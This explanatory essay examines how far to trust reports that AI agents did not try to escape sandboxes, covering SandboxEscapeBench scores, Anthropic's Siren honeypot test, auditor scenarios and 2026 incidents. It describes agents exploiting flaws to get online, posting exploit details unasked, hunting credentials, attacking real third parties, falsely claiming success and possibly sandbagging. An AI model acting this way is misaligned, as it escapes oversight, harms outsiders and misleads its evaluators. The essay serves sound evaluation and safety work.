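# How far to trust a report that an AI model did not try to escape its test environment

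## What a sandbox is, and four different claims about escape

AI developers test their models inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit the files, tools and networks a program can reach. They often report that a model did not try to get out, or that it seldom did. People outside the company can rarely check this because they see neither the environment nor the full records, so they have to rely on the report's wording. "It did not try to escape" can mean any of several claims, some of which need far more evidence than others.

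The models in these tests work as agents, which means they carry out a task by running commands and using tools over many steps. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent asked to repair a broken program will open the files, run the program, read the error, change a line and run it again, perhaps for hours, with nobody approving each step. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) traces the security risk to agents' ability to execute code, read and write files, and access networks.

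A sandbox limits where those commands can take effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), named after an AI-hosting platform that the company's models broke into, describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. The model itself usually runs somewhere else. Escape therefore usually means that the agent's commands reach a file, computer or network that the sandbox should have kept out of range. It seldom means that the model copies itself to another machine, which developers treat as a separate event. OpenAI's technical report on the same incident (2026) distinguishes the sandbox from the company's internal systems and from the public internet, and an agent could reach either of those without reaching the other.

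Sandboxes differ in strength. A container walls off part of a computer but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system, and is generally harder to escape. Few sandboxes are sealed completely. OpenAI, for example, let agents without internet access install software packages through an internal service. People decide what a sandbox lets through, and they sometimes get it wrong.

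Testers use sandboxes to observe bad behaviour where it does no damage, according to *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The need is greatest in cybersecurity tests, where testers commonly switch off the filters that block misuse to measure what the underlying model can do, so the sandbox has to provide more of the protection. An agent can also escape without a hostile aim. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes Claude "helpfully" escaping a sandbox to complete a task.

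Evaluators have to work out what happened in a test from its transcript, the stored record of the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes before it acts or answers. A logged command and the error it produced are events, whereas the model's explanation of why it ran the command is its own text. Anthropic cautions, in an alignment assessment of how its models behaved in several cybersecurity tests, that models do not always put everything they are thinking into the chain of thought. The transcripts in that assessment are also long, because each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Outsiders may get only part of a transcript. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models from two companies for AISI, they had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

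Within about two weeks, starting on 21 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions against real systems. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's case a "warning shot", and OpenAI used the same phrase in August.

### Four claims

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude did not "deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of the incidents. A hurried reader might take a sentence like that to mean any of the following.

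1. The model could not escape. This is a claim about a model and a sandbox together, and one successful crossing makes it false, whoever asked for it and however long it took. The crossing need not occur in the tests. If the same model gets out of the same sandbox next month, with more time or a better prompt, the claim was wrong from the start.

2. The model did not try in these runs. Here the claim covers a finite set of past runs. A single attempt in any of them makes it false, even if the attempt failed and even if nobody has noticed it. What a developer knows is usually a little weaker, namely that its search turned up no attempt. Anthropic's July search of its records missed an incident that a later search found.

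3. The model would not try elsewhere. This is a prediction, and an attempt in ordinary use would refute it, as would one in a test with a harder task or a stronger temptation. Every run in the original test could still be clean. Researchers at Anthropic, writing about audits of model behaviour, make the inference depend on whether a model behaves in the audit as it would outside one, and warn that it may not if it recognises the test.

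4. The model says it did not try. Only a record of the model saying something else makes this false. An escape attempt does not: a model can make one and then deny it, and the claim about its words stays true.

It is easy to overestimate how much past runs show about future ones. Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times and finds no escape attempt. If the agent had a 1% chance of trying in each run, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. The result is therefore evidence against rates of 1% or higher. But if the rate were 0.5%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be more than one in five, and a million runs of the same kind would contain about 5,000 attempts. This calculation also assumes that later runs resemble the tested ones, which is often in doubt.

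An agent's actions show whether it reached outside its sandbox, but whether it did so "deliberately", to use Anthropic's word, depends on what it believed about its surroundings. In July, Anthropic's evidence about those beliefs was largely what the models had written in their chains of thought, so its statement about what they did rested partly on their own account. Anthropic later conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements when it described their beliefs.

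### What counts as an attempt

In an invented case, a nature charity asks an agent for a table of garden bird counts over ten years. The agent's folder holds counts for every year except 2019. The agent requests the missing file from the charity's website, and the sandbox blocks the connection. It then tries each of the other connections it can see to find out whether any works. One does, because a technician forgot to disconnect the office's shared drive. The agent opens the drive, comes across a colleague's unpublished 2019 counts in a folder that nobody gave it, copies them and finishes the table.

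It is debatable whether the blocked request was an attempt to escape. The agent requested something outside the sandbox, but it may not have known there was a boundary, and plenty of ordinary software does the same when it checks for updates.

The search for a working connection looks worse because the agent had already been refused. Even so, not all testers count this kind of behavior as an escape attempt. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that agents often explore a test environment to understand what they can access, and distinguishes this from trying to break out.

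Opening the drive takes the agent across the boundary. Someone who thinks of escape as breaking something would still say the agent had not escaped, because nothing blocked its access. Copying the counts is a further step, since the agent now has something it was never given. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, which describes a test built at Anthropic, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) score reaching outside the sandbox separately from misaligned behaviour once there. Under their approach, the bird-counting agent would get one mark for opening the drive and might get another for copying the counts.

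Here, an escape attempt means an action aimed at reaching something beyond the sandbox boundary, whether or not it succeeds. By that definition, the agent's blocked request was its first attempt, and it made more as it looked for a way around the block. The definition is broad because it ignores what the agent knew, whether it broke anything and whether anyone was harmed, so a tester has to record those separately. This breadth makes a report of no attempts quite informative, and a reader with the transcripts can check most of it against the agent's actions without first deciding what the model believed. A report of many attempts is less informative, because some of them may be as innocent as a request for a missing file.

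Narrow definitions have the opposite effect. If only a forced exit through a working barrier counts, the agent in the example made no escape attempt, and neither did any agent that happened to find the way out open. When a developer reports "no escape attempts" without a definition, readers can't tell which of these results it is reporting.

An agent can learn a great deal without reaching for anything beyond the boundary, and even the wide definition doesn't cover this. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

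### Three kinds of crossing

The disclosures of summer 2026 involved boundaries in three different conditions, and the word "escape" fits them unequally well.

OpenAI's models left their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw to get past the controls that blocked their internet access. Nearly everyone would call that an escape.

In the cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. Anthropic said that OpenAI's models had exploited a novel vulnerability to get out, whereas its own had used "an open path".

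AISI's case had no technical barrier at that point. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and some of them used it to act against real people and organisations. AISI stated that this was not a case of a model escaping its sandbox. OpenAI (2026), one of whose models was involved, placed the line at AISI's "intended authorization boundary", meaning that the agents had permission to attack only a set of simulated networks. The prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but AISI had not told the agents which uses of the open internet were allowed, so part of the boundary existed only in the testers' intentions.

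A developer can therefore truthfully report that no model broke out of its sandbox even when a model has got into a stranger's computer. Readers have to ask separately whether anyone was harmed or whether the agent kept to its task.

The line between defeating a barrier and finding it open is also less firm than Anthropic's contrast suggests. Marchand and colleagues built a set of escape tasks, the easiest of which involve misconfigured containers, and they count getting out through a misconfiguration as an escape. Anthropic's models needed no such exploit to get online, so the two usages do not flatly contradict each other. They differ on how much an agent must do before its exit counts as an escape, and no published threshold settles that. The bird-counting agent is a borderline case because it broke nothing but found the open connection only by going looking after a refusal.

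### Capability tests and propensity tests

Developers and outside testers gather evidence on escape in two main ways. One is a capability test, which measures what a model can do when told to do it. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, the agent gets command-line access inside a container. It knows that it is in a container and that its objective is to get out, but not which weakness the testers have left for it. It succeeds only if it returns a piece of text stored outside the container. Because the agent is told to escape, the score does not measure whether the model would try unasked.

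A propensity test measures whether a model chooses to do something nobody asked it to do. O'Rahilly and Kaviani give models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and place something useful outside. Souly and colleagues apply the same idea to another kind of misconduct by having the model act as a research assistant inside an AI company and watching whether it sabotages safety research. They also examine separately whether the model can tell a test from real use, because a model that can tell the difference may behave well only in the test.

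This division follows a practical one in how developers protect themselves. As Anthropic explains it, training and instructions shape only what an agent tends to do, while the environment sets a hard limit on what it can reach. Capability tests give evidence about whether a model could escape a given sandbox, and propensity tests give evidence about whether it tried. Using propensity tests to judge whether the model would try in other settings also requires an argument about how closely the test resembles those settings.

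Each kind of result can mislead on its own. An agent that never noticed a way out, or had no use for one, will pass a propensity test without having decided against escaping. A model may score low on a capability test because it refused a task it could have done.

Both kinds of result can appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and their results, so a reader has to work out which kind a given passage describes. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026, includes a sandbox test among its examples of reckless behaviour. Futurism noted that a simulated user had instructed the model to try to escape. Escaping under that instruction is evidence of skill, but a different test is needed to find out whether the model would have tried to escape without it.

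## Tests of whether a model can escape

The escape tasks by Marchand and colleagues make up SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). AISI released it in March 2026 with a co-author from the University of Oxford.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

An agent that passes an escape test gets out of its sandbox, so the testers put that sandbox inside another. The inner one is a container they weakened on purpose, and the outer one is a virtual machine they hardened. A file on the virtual machine contains the flag, a short piece of hidden text. An agent that breaks out of the container can read the file, but the virtual machine still separates it from the computer running the test.

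The testers tell the agent that it is helping an ethical security company and may do anything necessary to complete the challenge. They describe the task as an escape game and tell the agent where the flag is. If the agent pauses without running a command, it automatically receives a message to carry on. The agent has an internet connection but no search tool. It doesn't need to be stealthy because no system monitors for intruders.

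The 18 tasks have weaknesses in the software that manages groups of containers, the software that runs each container, and the kernel (the shared core of the operating system). Some are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container more privileges than it needs. Others are published flaws that the testers left unpatched. The testers also wrote a working solution for every task, so a model cannot have failed because a task was impossible.

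One security expert graded the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, based largely on how long a professional who knew about container escapes would need. Two other experts graded the tasks independently. One gave the same grade as the first expert on 11 of the 18 tasks, and the other did so on 10. Each model had five trials at each task. Each trial had a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which restricted how long the model could keep working.

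Requiring the exact text of the flag was useful because some models did not reliably report their own results. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for such claims.

During development, models found four ways out of the sandbox that the testers had not planned. Two used default login details on the virtual machine, and two used kernel flaws other than the ones being tested. The testers closed these routes, but AISI took this as a sign that even security-conscious teams can easily leave gaps in the sandboxes they design. A developer who says that a model could not escape also relies on its own knowledge of the sandbox, which may be wrong.

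### Results by difficulty and budget

The table shows how often five of the models retrieved the flag. The first three had 2.5 million tokens per trial. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which the researchers tested later, had 100 million.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated expert time | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
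| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | 40% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes–2 hours | 0% | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes–1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | 0% | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |

The perfect scores on the easy tasks probably matter most in practice, because those tasks use the kind of configuration mistakes found in developers' own tools and in hastily built test environments. Marchand and colleagues write that no model in the first round succeeded at levels 4 or 5, the hardest, but their full results show that Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials on one level 5 task.

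Human estimates of a task's difficulty only roughly predict how hard it will be for a model. GPT-5.5 never solved a level 4 task, yet it succeeded in almost half its runs at level 5. Level 4 had only two tasks, so this may just reflect which weaknesses the testers chose. Even so, testers can't assume that a model that fails at one level will fail all tasks at higher levels.

In the first round, each doubling of the token budget raised the average success rate across many tasks by about the same number of percentage points, though individual tasks need not follow this pattern. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker or an uncontrolled agent could afford many attempts.

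Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 84% of its runs. It had forty times the token budget of the earlier models, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more tokens. Other tests suggest that the model itself accounts for some of it. On a separate set of cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on even the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens.

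On the harder escape tasks, the newer models stopped improving as their budgets grew, but they may not have reached the limit of their skill. Agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying to exploit it and could then run no further commands. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved an unresponsive sandbox, as did 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable for estimating danger, but a crash is much weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill to escape.

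### The Mythos Preview episode

Mythos Preview's best-known escape happened in a different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes an early version working on a secured sandbox computer that could reach only a few approved online services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model developed a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who learned of its success from that unexpected email.

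Without being asked, the model then posted details of the exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites, in what Anthropic describes as an effort to demonstrate its success. Anthropic adds that the sandbox was separate from the system running the model, and that the model did not show it could reach its own weights, the learned numbers a copy would need to run elsewhere.

The user had told the model to break through a security barrier, so the breakout is evidence only of ability. A model that stayed inside would have failed at the task or refused it. The posting is evidence about what the model does unasked, but it comes from a single run and happened after the user had given that instruction.

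Not all later accounts separate the escape from the posting. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites them together as an example of reckless, deceptive and unauthorised actions in pursuit of users' goals. The user had authorised the escape, so only the posting fits that description well. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page, part of a public catalogue of AI failures, separates them better by naming the incident after the posting and noting that the model had instructions to get around the network restrictions.

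The system card also describes cases that are stronger and more direct evidence than the famous one of whether the model would leave a sandbox unprompted. In a number of instances, early versions of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials or tried to get around sandboxing or raise their own access. Anthropic believes they were using unwanted means to finish the tasks users had given them. In several cases they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

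### The argument from inability

A model that cannot get out of its sandbox cannot do harm outside it, whatever it is inclined to do. In 2024 AI developers relied mainly on such arguments to show that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). But a report of good behaviour loses most of its value if the model could not escape, because it would have stayed inside whether or not it was inclined to leave.

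A model with little skill at escaping can still reveal an inclination to escape by trying and failing. But if it notices no opening, or correctly judges that the barrier will hold, its transcript may show no attempt even if it has that inclination.

Proving that a model cannot escape takes more than a low test score. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps. Testers work out how a system could cause harm and design simpler tasks that it would have to be able to do first. They show that it fails those tasks even after further training meant to help it succeed. They also have to argue that the training brings out whatever ability the system has, that the system will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the system and its users.

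A test with few trials can miss a model's ability to escape. By the 95% intervals that Marchand and colleagues use, a model that fails all five of its trials could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. On one level 4 task, Mythos Preview succeeded once in five runs. If its true success rate was 20%, another five runs would all fail about a third of the time, and more often if the rate was lower. A tester who saw only those failures might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

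The budget can also be too small. AISI runs a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with less than 30 million tokens, twelve times the original budget for the escape tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models in an AISI study solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only when the budget passed 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the testing company Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. A report that a model "could not escape" therefore means little unless it states the budget.

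Some models fail because they stop trying. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs on SandboxEscapeBench, against 49% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. They also found that GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before the budget ran out in 92% of its failures. About 46% of its runs contained language resembling a refusal, often because it had not been given proof of authorisation. They attribute a large share of such models' failures to these refusals, so GPT-5.2's low score is poor evidence that it was less able to escape.

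An open refusal appears in the transcript, but deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect because a model that fails on purpose can follow the same dead ends as one that lacks the skill. The extra training that *Safety Cases* calls for partly addresses this, since a model that had been holding back might then start to succeed. SandboxEscapeBench has no such step, and its testers used a short prompt and made no special effort to coax the models. The models' successes are solid evidence of ability, because a model can't fake possession of the flag, but their failures show only what they did under those conditions.

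Developers sometimes argue that a model cannot do harm because it lacks some tool or form of access. This argument becomes less convincing as agents grow more autonomous. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that a highly autonomous system could acquire the missing tool or access without anyone intending to provide it.

Even a sound finding of inability can go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview four and a half months later, on 7 April 2026. Over that time, the best score at level 5 rose from 14% to 87%, partly because of the larger budget. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments and later, as their systems crossed dangerous thresholds, need other reasons for thinking that the systems would not use their abilities to cause unacceptable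 harm.

Escaping through a previously unknown flaw is harder, and models remained unable to do it for a little longer. Outside testers reported that an early version of Mythos Preview was highly capable of escaping through known weaknesses but found no new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic treated the outside results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. In July OpenAI disclosed the escape through a previously unknown flaw. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by the security company Sophos, calls the flaw a zero-day, the usual term for one that defenders have had no time to fix. That case involved different models and a different sandbox, so it does not contradict the April result, but it does mean that developers can no longer assume that patching every known flaw will prevent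 escape.

### When restraint is informative

Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox in half the runs in which it notices a way out. If it notices one in every run, the chance of ten runs without an attempt is about one in a thousand, so that result would be strong evidence against such an inclination. If it notices one in only 2% of runs, the chance is about 90%, and the same result would be almost no evidence. A report that gives only the number of runs without an attempt omits the most important figure, which is how often the model noticed a way out.

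A capability test helps fill that gap, provided it uses the same model, sandbox, tools and budget as the runs in the report. If the model can't escape even when told to, its clean record may be due more to the sandbox than to the model. If it escapes easily, then escape was possible in the reported runs, and the absence of attempts is some evidence in the model's favour.

The model must also have been able to notice the opening, and escaping when told to does not show that it could. In SandboxEscapeBench the agent knows to look for a weakness, whereas an agent fixing a spreadsheet has no particular reason to look. Finding the weakness can be a large part of the difficulty. When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which type of weakness was present, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled, so in many of its earlier failures it may have been able to exploit the weakness but not found it.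 GPT-5 gained little from the same hints.

A tester can put an easy opening where the agent is likely to find it while working. That is one reason to weaken a sandbox deliberately in a propensity test, as O'Rahilly and Kaviani do. The transcript can then show whether the agent found the opening and what it did next. If the agent never found the opening, the run is evidence about how well it was hidden, and the tester should not count the run as restraint.

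## Tests of whether a model will escape when tempted

O'Rahilly and Kaviani published Siren on 24 November 2026. This propensity test places something useful outside a weakened sandbox. Security specialists call such a decoy a honeypot, hence the title of Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

### How Siren works

Each run starts with a routine job in software development or operations (keeping computer systems running). The agent does the job inside one of 26 sandboxes that the testers deliberately weakened. Some are ordinary containers or virtual machines. Others use gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel it shares with the host, or Linux namespaces, which limit what a program can see of the machine it runs on.

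The testers place bait outside the sandbox. It may be a file, a login credential or a service that imitates part of the internet, and it would make the agent's task easier. They also add what Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, calls "tempters", such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The task text neither asks the agent to leave the sandbox nor authorises it to use anything outside, according to 杨's (2026) report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*.

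The weakened sandbox runs inside a hardened one, much as in SandboxEscapeBench, so an agent that escapes the inner sandbox finds only what the testers have set up.

Combining the sandboxes, jobs, bait and pressure gives more than 1,700 scenarios. Anthropic fixed these in advance and gave every model the same set. It tested six models: Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. All six ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic now runs Siren on each new Claude model before release.

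Siren's instructions do not spell out the boundary, so its design suits a problem that Anthropic has described in its own products. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

### Reaching outside, using the bait and misusing it

Siren measures three behaviors, from least to most serious. The first is reaching outside, which means accessing or trying to access something beyond the boundary. The second is using what was found there. The third is misaligned use, which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

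The bird-counting agent's copying of the 2019 counts into its table would count as use. Whether that use was misaligned depends on how the grader reads the request. One grader might think that "make a table covering ten years" lets the agent take data from any office file it can open, while another might think that a colleague's unpublished data is plainly off limits.

The four most recent models (Mythos 5.2 and the three 5.5 models) reached outside in 21% to 32% of the 1,700 scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

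An agent must reach outside before it can misuse the bait, so dividing the rate of misuse by the rate of reaching outside shows how often reaching outside led to misuse. For the recent models, this figure is between about 2% and 8%. Each model crossed the boundary, or tried to, in hundreds of scenarios, and in the great majority of those it did nothing afterwards that the graders judged indefensible.

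A developer could truthfully summarise these results as "the model reached outside its sandbox in up to a third of cases" or as "the model misbehaved in fewer than 2% of cases". Under the broad definition of an attempt, the larger number is the relevant one for judging whether the model tried to escape. The smaller number is closer to what most people worry about, but it depends more on the grader. Some Siren scenarios give the agent broad authority over its machine, and a grader who takes that text at face value will accept more of the agent's actions as reasonable. Two teams reading the same transcripts could therefore agree almost entirely on which agents reached outside and still publish different rates of misaligned use.

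In a separate Anthropic escape evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, according to Faisal. Sonnet 5.5 did so 5.1% of the time, and the rates for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 were 3.3% and 3.1%. The improvement since Mythos 5 therefore does not depend on the particular scenarios in Siren, although Anthropic ran both evaluations.

Anthropic is not sure why the newer models do better. Its researchers think training may have helped, both through examples of good conduct and through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in environments that taught the models to respect boundaries. The reason matters because, if the training tasks closely resembled Siren's, the models may have learned to behave well only in that sort of task.

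### Which instructions changed the rates

Because the scenarios are fixed, the testers could change one part of the text and measure the effect. Pressure made surprisingly little difference. Removing the deadlines and the warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside the test environment by at most 6 percentage points.

Text that gave the model broad authority over its machine mattered much more, as did text that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked. Faisal reports that removing such text cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. That is a large effect, given that the recent models' overall rates were 21% to 32%. An engineer might write either instruction in good faith, and an instruction to look everywhere, taken literally, doesn't limit where the model looks.

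This finding weakens one argument for staged temptation. Testers can infer that a model which resists their temptations will also stay inside its sandbox when nobody tempts it, but only if they know what tempts a model. A designer relying on intuition would probably have focused mostly on deadlines and dire consequences, since those push people into cutting corners. Such a test could look severe and still miss many of the crossings that follow a polite request for a thorough search.

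Instructions can also lower the rate. Anthropic added a passage to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) that named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary. One rule was to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". This made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. 杨 adds that the rate for the recent models fell to about 2% or lower. A fall from 21% or more to about 2% is a drop of around 90%, so the 68% reduction must have come from Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, which were among the models most likely to reach outside without the rules.

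Models may also become less likely to follow rules during a long run. Anthropic's study of the summer's incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), tested a scope reminder on Mythos 5 using resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the text. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 near points where it had taken harmful actions and inserted a message that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action, and it never stopped without a reminder. These replays began in the middle of an attack, so they are a harder test than a routine job with the rules stated at the start. They are still a reason to test whether agents follow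 rules over runs as long as those they will carry out in real use.

Another change gave the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in its sandbox, which cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. Without the tool, an agent that finds a weakness and cannot otherwise finish its task has to either exploit the weakness or abandon the task. In some cases, then, agents seem to reach outside partly because they have no good way to report that they are stuck.

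O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to tune auto mode, a feature in many Anthropic products that checks an agent's actions before they run. Unlike a rule in the prompt, auto mode can stop an action the model has already chosen, so a low rate with auto mode switched on partly reflects the checker.

With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode all in place, the six models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of them and to 0.1% in Mythos 5, which would be about two scenarios in 1,700. Anthropic warns that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws. It also says the rates from Siren are not probabilities of escape in real use.

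The same model's rate can therefore be near 30% or near 2%, depending on a few sentences in its instructions. A report that a model stayed in its sandbox is hard to interpret unless it includes those sentences. If the tested agents had explicit boundary rules, the result shows how well the model follows those rules, and customers who leave them out can't assume the same behaviour.

### Scenarios built by an automated auditor

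Eleven weeks before Siren appeared, Anthropic published results from a different kind of test of how models respond to temptation. After the summer's incidents, it used its automated auditor to find out how its newer models would have behaved in similar situations. The auditor is an AI system that builds a situation around the model under test and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic uses it on every new model and has publicly released a simpler version called Petri.

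The company built three scenarios, which have since become a standard part of its tests before release.

In the capture-the-flag scenario, the model can get the flag only by going outside the stated scope, onto a realistic imitation of the internet. The scenario reproduces conduct from Anthropic's own incidents and from the one at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the AISI incident. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

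The sandbox scenario uses tasks from general software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, and operations instead of hacking. The model cannot complete them without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary. For this scenario, Anthropic counted runs in which the model made a concrete attempt to cross the boundary.

In the third scenario, Anthropic recreated a simplified form of the attack on Hugging Face. The task had no honest solution, and Anthropic told the model in the prompt that exploiting an unrelated weakness did not count. To get the flag anyway, the model had to break through several simulated systems in turn. Anthropic made each break-in easy because it wanted to measure willingness rather than skill. The model could also find notes, supposedly from other agents, explaining how to carry out the attack.

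The table gives the share of runs in which each model showed the behaviour that Anthropic was counting.

| Model | Capture the flag: severe harm | Sandbox: attempted crossing | Hugging Face replay: attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
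| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs for the capture-the-flag scenario. If each model had that many, a rate near 30% could vary by about 7 points either way by chance, which is enough to explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The gap between those two and Mythos 5 is far too wide to be chance. The two newer models are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but four earlier models did severe harm less often than either of them. This may be partly because weaker models can fail before they do anything severe.

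The sandbox column shows a clearer downward trend and a different ranking of the models. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to try to cross the sandbox boundary but did much better than the worst model on severe harm. A model's behavior under one kind of temptation is evidently a poor guide to its behavior under another.

Anthropic's commentary on the sandbox results does not quite match its chart. According to the caption, Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the chart shows Sonnet 4.6 highest at 70%, with Mythos 5 at 59%. The text compares Mythos 5 with Anthropic's "other frontier models", which perhaps excludes the mid-sized Sonnet line, but even then Opus 4.6 was only three points behind Mythos 5. The text and chart also differ slightly on Mythos 5.1, which "almost never" probed the boundary according to the text and did so in 0% of runs according to the chart.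 These can both be true if the chart rounds a very low rate down, but anyone relying on a report of no attempts needs to know whether there were a few or none.

The zeros in the Hugging Face column are more convincing because Anthropic also tested a model that it expected to misbehave. Researchers had deliberately trained this version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score by means the task's designers did not intend. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the ordinary models' zeros were not simply the result of an attack too hard to find or carry out. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason for the differences between models in the sandbox scenario, but has not confirmed this.

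### Fixed scenarios and adaptive ones

When two models are tested on the same fixed scenarios, any difference in their results comes from the models, apart from chance and grading errors. Testers can also change one sentence in a scenario and compare the results, which is how Anthropic learned that deadlines hardly matter. But a fixed set contains only the situations its designers thought of. It also becomes less useful over time, because a developer can train later models on similar tasks, intentionally or not.

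An automated auditor can adapt to what the model does, so it may reach situations that no designer wrote down. But this makes each run different, and the rate depends on how hard and cleverly the auditor pushed the model. Anthropic has reservations about using the auditor's results to rank models precisely, because they depend on details of how the auditor works. It thinks the capture-the-flag rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. It also does not know how often the conditions that led to harm, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in ordinary use.

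An auditor also has to make its scenario convincing. An AI writes the people in these scenarios, and their messages can sound AI-written. In every capture-the-flag run with severe harm, the model had written that some part of the situation was fake, so the rates may be weaker evidence of how models would treat real targets than they seem.

A high rate from an auditor may exaggerate how often a model misbehaves, while a low rate from a fixed set of tests may mean that the set leaves out situations in which the model would misbehave. A low rate from an auditor can't automatically be trusted either, as the results for Mythos 5.1 show.

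### Why Mythos 5.1 scored 0% in one test and 12.7% in another

In September, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that Mythos 5.1 tried to leave its sandbox 0% of the time, to the nearest percentage point, in a scenario designed to provoke such attempts. In Siren, the same model misused outside material in 12.7% of scenarios, so it must have reached outside at least that often. The first test used an auditor that actively tries to elicit bad behaviour, which ought to have produced a higher rate than Siren's, but the rate was lower.

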